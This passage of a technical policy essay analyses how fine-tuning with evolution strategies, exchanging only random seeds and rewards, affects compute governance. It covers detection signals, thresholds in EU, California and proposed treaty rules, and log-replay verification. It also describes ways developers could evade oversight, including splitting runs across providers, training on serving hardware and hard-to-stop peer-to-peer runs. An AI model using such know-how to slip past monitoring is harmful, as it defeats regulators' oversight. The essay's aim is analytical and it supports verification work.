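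On tasks with known answers, the number of trials usually matters more than bandwidth. In the *SeedFlood* comparison, the seed method needed about 13 times as much arithmetic as gradient training. In the table, occasional LoRA exchanges at 1 megabit per second add 2.8 hours to gradient training. If ES took 13 times as long to compute, it would finish first only when the gradient run needed less than 14 minutes of computing.

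ES also needs the whole model on every worker. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 gigabytes, more than any home graphics card can hold. The pipeline method behind Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B avoids this limit by splitting the layers across machines. Several machines could act as one ES worker in the same way, each holding and perturbing a few layers, but they would have to pass data to one another for every token they generated, so the network would again carry far more than seeds and scalars.

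### How far internet training can grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth was unlikely to limit training over the internet soon. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic techniques, local steps and one-byte numbers. Adding stronger compression could allow a model about eight times larger, and overlapping the exchanges with computation could roughly double that size. These techniques reduce quality somewhat, and developers have not tested all of them together at large scale.

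Finding enough computers is the harder problem. The largest internet training runs at the time used about 1,000 times less computation than the training of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold per year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will do so this decade.

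Epoch AI estimates that training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on comparisons with Folding@home and the Bitcoin network. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached $2.43\times10^{18}$ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform about $2\times10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model such as GPT-4. The equipment in the Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre that could perform $3\times10^{27}$ operations.

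The low end of that range may be too optimistic. Epoch AI puts the network behind Covenant-72B at $9\times10^{17}$ operations per second, so a network matching Folding@home would be less than three times as fast. The high end assumes people would invest in AI training as heavily as they have in Bitcoin.

These limits matter much less for fine-tuning. The Countdown run in the time budget generates 1.5 billion tokens, which takes about $2.4\times10^{19}$ operations, 20,000 times fewer than training Covenant-72B took. Thirty machines can do this in a day whether or not they use gradients.

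## What an outside observer can still detect

Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and computation used to build it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why computation is easier to control than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can notice, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Seed-and-scalar exchange removes some of the signs observers use, but it still needs chips, electricity and people.

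### What each signal reveals

A cloud company knows which chips a customer rents, for how long, how they are connected and how much data they send. An internet provider can see how much data passes between two addresses, but usually not what the data contains. Electricity meters record the power a site uses, and infrared satellite images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Chip makers and customs offices have records of sales, and the people who work on a training run know what it is for.

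The table shows how fine-tuning with seeds and scalars changes each signal, compared with sending full gradients at every step.

| Signal | Effect of seed-and-scalar exchange |
|---|---|
| Bulk traffic between sites | Removed |
| Fast links between machines | Removed |
| One large cluster | No longer necessary |
| Difference between training and serving a model | Weakened |
| Total electricity use | Remains, but spread over the sites |
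| Chip sales and ownership | Remains |
| Cloud accounts and bills | Remains |
| People who know about the run | Remains |

Network traffic changes the most. Over 500 updates of the 8-billion-parameter model, each worker would send 8 terabytes if it shared full gradients, whereas the seeds and rewards from all the workers total 180 kilobytes. The first download of the model is far larger than the seeds and rewards, but many people download public models for other reasons.

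Some rules have defined large clusters partly by network speed. According to Ansari, US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both $10^{20}$ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Scattered workers that exchange a few bytes per trial would never meet the networking threshold.

ES also makes training harder to distinguish from serving, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power, network traffic, and processor and memory use. Those tests took place in a cooperative setting, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. Most of the work in ES is forward passes, which a machine also runs when serving a model. A classifier that learned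 to recognize backward passes and bursts of gradient traffic would probably do worse on ES, but this needs testing.

Someone with access to the machine could still distinguish ES from serving a model. A company that serves a model usually leaves its parameters unchanged for days or weeks. An ES worker changes them at every update and generates billions of random numbers each time. Comparing checksums of the parameters an hour apart would reveal the change. Someone who can see only electricity use and traffic volume has much less evidence.

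Electricity use doesn't depend on how the workers communicate, but a small run uses little. Thirty GPUs drawing 400 watts each for 15 hours would use 180 kilowatt-hours, which is roughly what 500 updates would take if each perturbed model wrote 200 answers of 1,000 tokens. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day. Even for runs as large as BLOOM's, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

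On tasks where ES needs much more arithmetic than gradient training, the remaining signals would be stronger, because reaching the same result would use more chip-hours and electricity and lead to larger cloud bills.

### Runs with and without an owner

Kryś and colleagues separate two kinds of training that policy discussions often confuse. They call it distributed training when one organization coordinates machines at several sites. OpenAI and Google have trained models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 this way, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. They call it decentralized training when members of a community contribute machines and no central organization coordinates them.

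A distributed run has an owner with staff, contracts and buildings, whom a regulator can question, while a decentralized run may have nobody who is clearly responsible. ES can work either way. If a main process broadcasts the new parameters, the run depends on whoever operates that process, but workers that exchange seeds and rewards directly could run without a main process.

Kryś and colleagues worry about three effects on governance. One is "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. A developer divides one training run among several cloud companies so that no company sees enough computation to report it. The whole run may still be above the legal threshold, but the companies would have to share information to find out. Exchanging only seeds and scalars would also produce little of the traffic that might otherwise show that the parts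 are connected.

They also expect large runs to become harder to detect, though this is true of every method of training over the internet. ES needs less traffic than gradient methods, but those methods had already made a single data centre unnecessary.

Finally, runs may become harder to stop. A government can order a data centre to switch off its machines, but in a peer-to-peer network the remaining machines can reorganize and continue. With ES, every worker has the complete current model, so removing one of 30 workers reduces the number of trials by only a thirtieth. Even if all of them stopped, each would still have a copy of the partly fine-tuned model. The same is true of DiLoCo, but not of the pipeline runs described earlier.

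Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. INTELLECT-2, for example, relied on a trusted cluster to compute the gradients, and shutting down that cluster would have stopped the training. ES could work without such a cluster, which may matter more for governance than its smaller messages.

Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls on chips to work. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but not how many a run needs, so whoever has the most chips keeps an advantage. They suggest that export controls also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside each machine. Memory is a sensible target for ES too, because every worker has to hold the whole model. The equipment that links GPUs inside a machine matters less if the model fits on one GPU.

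They also want better identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads and controls built into chips, but consider all of this work preliminary. They don't argue that governments should prevent decentralized training. It could use private data that people don't want to hand over, and reduce the power of a few large companies. If the models it produces stay far behind the leading ones, governments may not need to intervene.

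### Which controls exist today

Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 controls that work through hardware or access to it: seven for monitoring, six for verifying what developers claim, and seven for enforcement. It rates each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls are deployable now. Identity checks, chip registries and software that estimates a chip's location are "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

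In a location check, several servers at known locations each send the chip a coded question and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server that sent the question. The check works the same way whether the chip is computing gradients or scoring perturbations.

Meters built into chips could directly count the operations in every ES trial, even though ES has no backward pass. But a meter also counts the operations used to serve a model, so a large total doesn't prove that anyone was training. These meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then about 4 more years to be in enough chips. Ansari finds that, across the taxonomy, the controls an international treaty would most need are the least developed.

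A chip registry is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Registering every graphics card in a home computer would be much harder than registering the chips in data centres, and small ES runs could use those cards. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated gradient training over the internet and found that traffic monitoring was weak and that chip tracking, registration and whistleblowing were stronger.

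Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, doubts the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern, and sees only a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. *It's Just Distributed Computing* describes AI as a general function of that system. Governing AI would then require controlling chips, cloud services, networks, data and software all at once, which, according to Ansari's summary, Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

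Mueller's argument applies well to small fine-tuning runs. If a few dozen ordinary computers can fine-tune a public model overnight, a rule against it could be enforced only by monitoring what people do on ordinary computers. The argument is weaker for the largest training runs, which still need thousands of fast chips from a handful of factories. A government can track those chips without controlling the rest of computing. Ansari takes Mueller's objection seriously, and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

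### How much computation a run uses

The example above has 8 billion parameters, 30 perturbations, 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each and 500 updates. At two operations per parameter per token, the whole run takes

$$2 \times (8\times10^9) \times 30 \times 200 \times 1{,}000 \times 500 = 4.8\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. To rebuild the perturbations, the 30 workers together generate $3.6\times10^{15}$ random numbers. Even at 100 operations per number, this is less than 1% of the total FLOPs.

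The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not.

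The example uses about 1/2,000 of the compute their limit allows for further training, and about 1/200 of the amount at which monitoring starts. With a model of 671 billion parameters, the size in Epoch AI's estimate, it would take $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP if every parameter were used for every token, which is still below the monitoring threshold.

Scher and colleagues would also require inspectors to monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is meant to make large secret runs too slow to be worthwhile, since 16 H100s running at their theoretical maximum would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Joining many small clusters over the internet could defeat that purpose, so chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or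 if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Scattered ES workers would fall under the last condition, however little data they exchange. But the example is too small for the cap to matter. If each of the 30 GPUs performs 100 trillion operations per second, as assumed earlier, together they match about three H100s. Their owner could put them all in one room and still be far below the cap. The run is small enough that it can go unmonitored even if its workers exchange more than seeds and scalars.

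### How the rules count forward passes

Some definitions of training might miss ES because it has no backward pass. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters with "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", which clearly includes ES. They would also limit runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so ES runs that large would be allowed only if the list included ES.

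The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains how it counts computation. Under its basic test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can generate language or certain other content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

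Someone who modifies another developer's model may become a provider too. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is exceeding a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. In 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to reach these thresholds.

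Under these guidelines, the compute total includes any computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The annex doesn't mention evolution strategies (ES), but ES trials seem to fit this description, because each reward determines how far the model moves along a perturbation. The Commission exempts evaluations that only diagnose a model. An ES trial resembles an evaluation in that it runs the model and scores its answers, but the score then changes the parameters.

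For ordinary training, the Commission suggests counting six operations per parameter per token, which covers a forward and a backward pass. ES runs only forward passes, so this formula would give $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP in the example, three times the true figure. Developers may use another method if they expect its error to be within 30%, so they should count two operations instead.

It could be harder to determine who is responsible for a run than how many operations it used. If a group of people or organizations has a model built and puts it on the EU market, the Commission usually treats the group's coordinator as the provider, though in some cases the provider may be the group itself. A peer-to-peer run might have no coordinator and no formal group.

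California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. According to Rahman's summary, it requires developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents. The example run is two million times smaller, so whether fine-tuning is counted separately or added to the original training would matter only for a developer whose model was already at the threshold.

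*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to limit the most powerful AI, counts a fine-tuned model's computation as that of the original model plus the fine-tuning and any data preparation. A small ES run on a very large model would therefore produce a model with a very large total. This total reflects the model's capabilities better than a separate limit on fine-tuning would, but calculating it requires the original developer's figures.

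The table compares the example with the thresholds that apply to one run or one model.

| Threshold | FLOP | Times larger than the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts | $10^{22}$ | 210 |
| EU, modified model, original figure unknown | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 690 |
| Scher and colleagues, limit on further training | $10^{23}$ | 2,100 |
| Scher and colleagues, limit on any training | $10^{24}$ | 21,000 |
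| EU, modified systemic-risk model, original figure unknown | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | 69,000 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | 2.1 million |

Fine-tuning with gradients also usually takes little computation. Ansari cites an estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, and is so widespread that regulators could hardly track it.

### Whether the seed method makes detection harder

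For most fine-tuning today, exchanging seeds and scalars instead of gradients would make little difference to an outside observer, because gradient training already needs so little bandwidth that traffic is a poor signal. In the time budget from the previous section, workers that exchanged LoRA gradients every 30 updates would each transfer about 1.3 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with a few hundred kilobytes for seeds and scalars. An hour of high-definition video often uses more than 1.3 gigabytes.

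Current law doesn't depend on that signal. Ansari points out that the EU, UK and former US rules all rely on computation figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check them. Developers can count ES trials as easily as gradient steps, and a dishonest developer could misreport either.

ES also doesn't help much with the runs that worry regulators most. The thresholds apply to training large models from scratch, where ES performs worst. A run that needs far more chips and electricity would be easier to notice, even if it hardly used the network.

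The argument that ES makes runs harder to detect depends partly on larger populations, because thousands of workers could join a run and still exchange only kilobytes per update. If large populations improved fine-tuning a lot, scattered machines could carry out runs that now need a data centre.

To reach $10^{23}$ FLOP with the example's model, questions and number of updates, the workers would need 62,500 perturbations per update instead of 30. If the effective rank is low, the theory described earlier predicts diminishing returns well before that number. Researchers have not yet shown how much that many perturbations would improve a language model.

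A more serious concern is that ES can train on machines meant only for serving models. Scher and colleagues want to halt most large-scale training but let people keep using existing AI. Their inspectors would first check whether chips are serving models or training them. The two tasks differ in arithmetic, memory use and traffic when training uses gradients, but much less when it uses ES. A data centre permitted to serve models could therefore also fine-tune them, and it would have far more computing power than 30 home machines.

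This problem would arise even if all the machines were in one building, because it comes from the missing backward pass, not the small messages. Physical inspection would partly solve it. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to monitored chips at first, which would let them check whether the parameters keep changing. Their proposed limits also cover chips designed for serving as well as those designed for training. Classifiers that rely only on power and traffic would be a poor substitute for physical access.

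Ansari expects the line between training and serving to blur even without ES, because models increasingly improve their answers by doing more computation while in use. No threshold on training captures that computation, so regulators already have this problem and ES would add to it.

All of this rests on analysis and simulation. Kryś and colleagues reason from the properties of training methods, Ansari reviews other people's work, and Rahman extrapolates from published experiments with gradients. None of them reports a field test in which observers tried to find a training run on scattered machines. The 95% accuracy of the workload classifiers was measured, but only in cooperative settings. A useful test would use the same machines to serve a model, fine-tune it with LoRA and fine-tune it with ES. It would then measure how often observers with cloud records, power data or physical access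 identified each workload correctly, and how often they raised false alarms.

### Checking a run from its log

Exchanging only seeds and rewards could make it easier to verify a run that a developer has declared, because an inspector could replay the log of seeds and rewards.

Researchers have proposed a similar method for gradient training, called proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves copies of the parameters and records which data was used for training after each copy. An inspector then picks a stretch of training, repeats it from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next copy. Each copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. Ansari considers these protocols to be at the research stage.

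The ES log for the whole example is tiny by comparison. An inspection could have four steps.

1. The developer hands over the log, the starting model, the training settings, the questions and the finished model.
2. The inspector replays all 500 updates, which takes a little over an hour at 30 billion random numbers per second.
3. The inspector compares the rebuilt model with the finished one.
4. During the replay, the inspector stops at randomly chosen updates and repeats some of the trials to check their rewards.

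If the models match, the log almost certainly describes how the parameters changed, since a model trained another way would have no such short log. The inspector would need to allow for small rounding differences or use the same hardware.

A match doesn't prove that the rewards came from honest trials, so the fourth step is necessary. Repeating 150 of the 15,000 trials in the example, at 100 seconds each, would take one GPU about four hours. This also checks the reported computation, because the number of trials and the length of the answers give the FLOP. But the log can only give a minimum, because a developer might have run extra trials and left them out of the update, and these would leave no trace in the finished model.

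The inspector can also test the rebuilt model as it was at any point in training, for example to find out when it learned a dangerous skill. With gradient training, the inspector can test only the copies the developer saved.

All of this depends on the developer keeping the log, and none of it helps an inspector find an undeclared run. Scher and colleagues would require developers to submit their training code, data and an estimate of the computation before any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. A regulator could also require the log, which takes almost no storage, but a run as small as the example would still be exempt.
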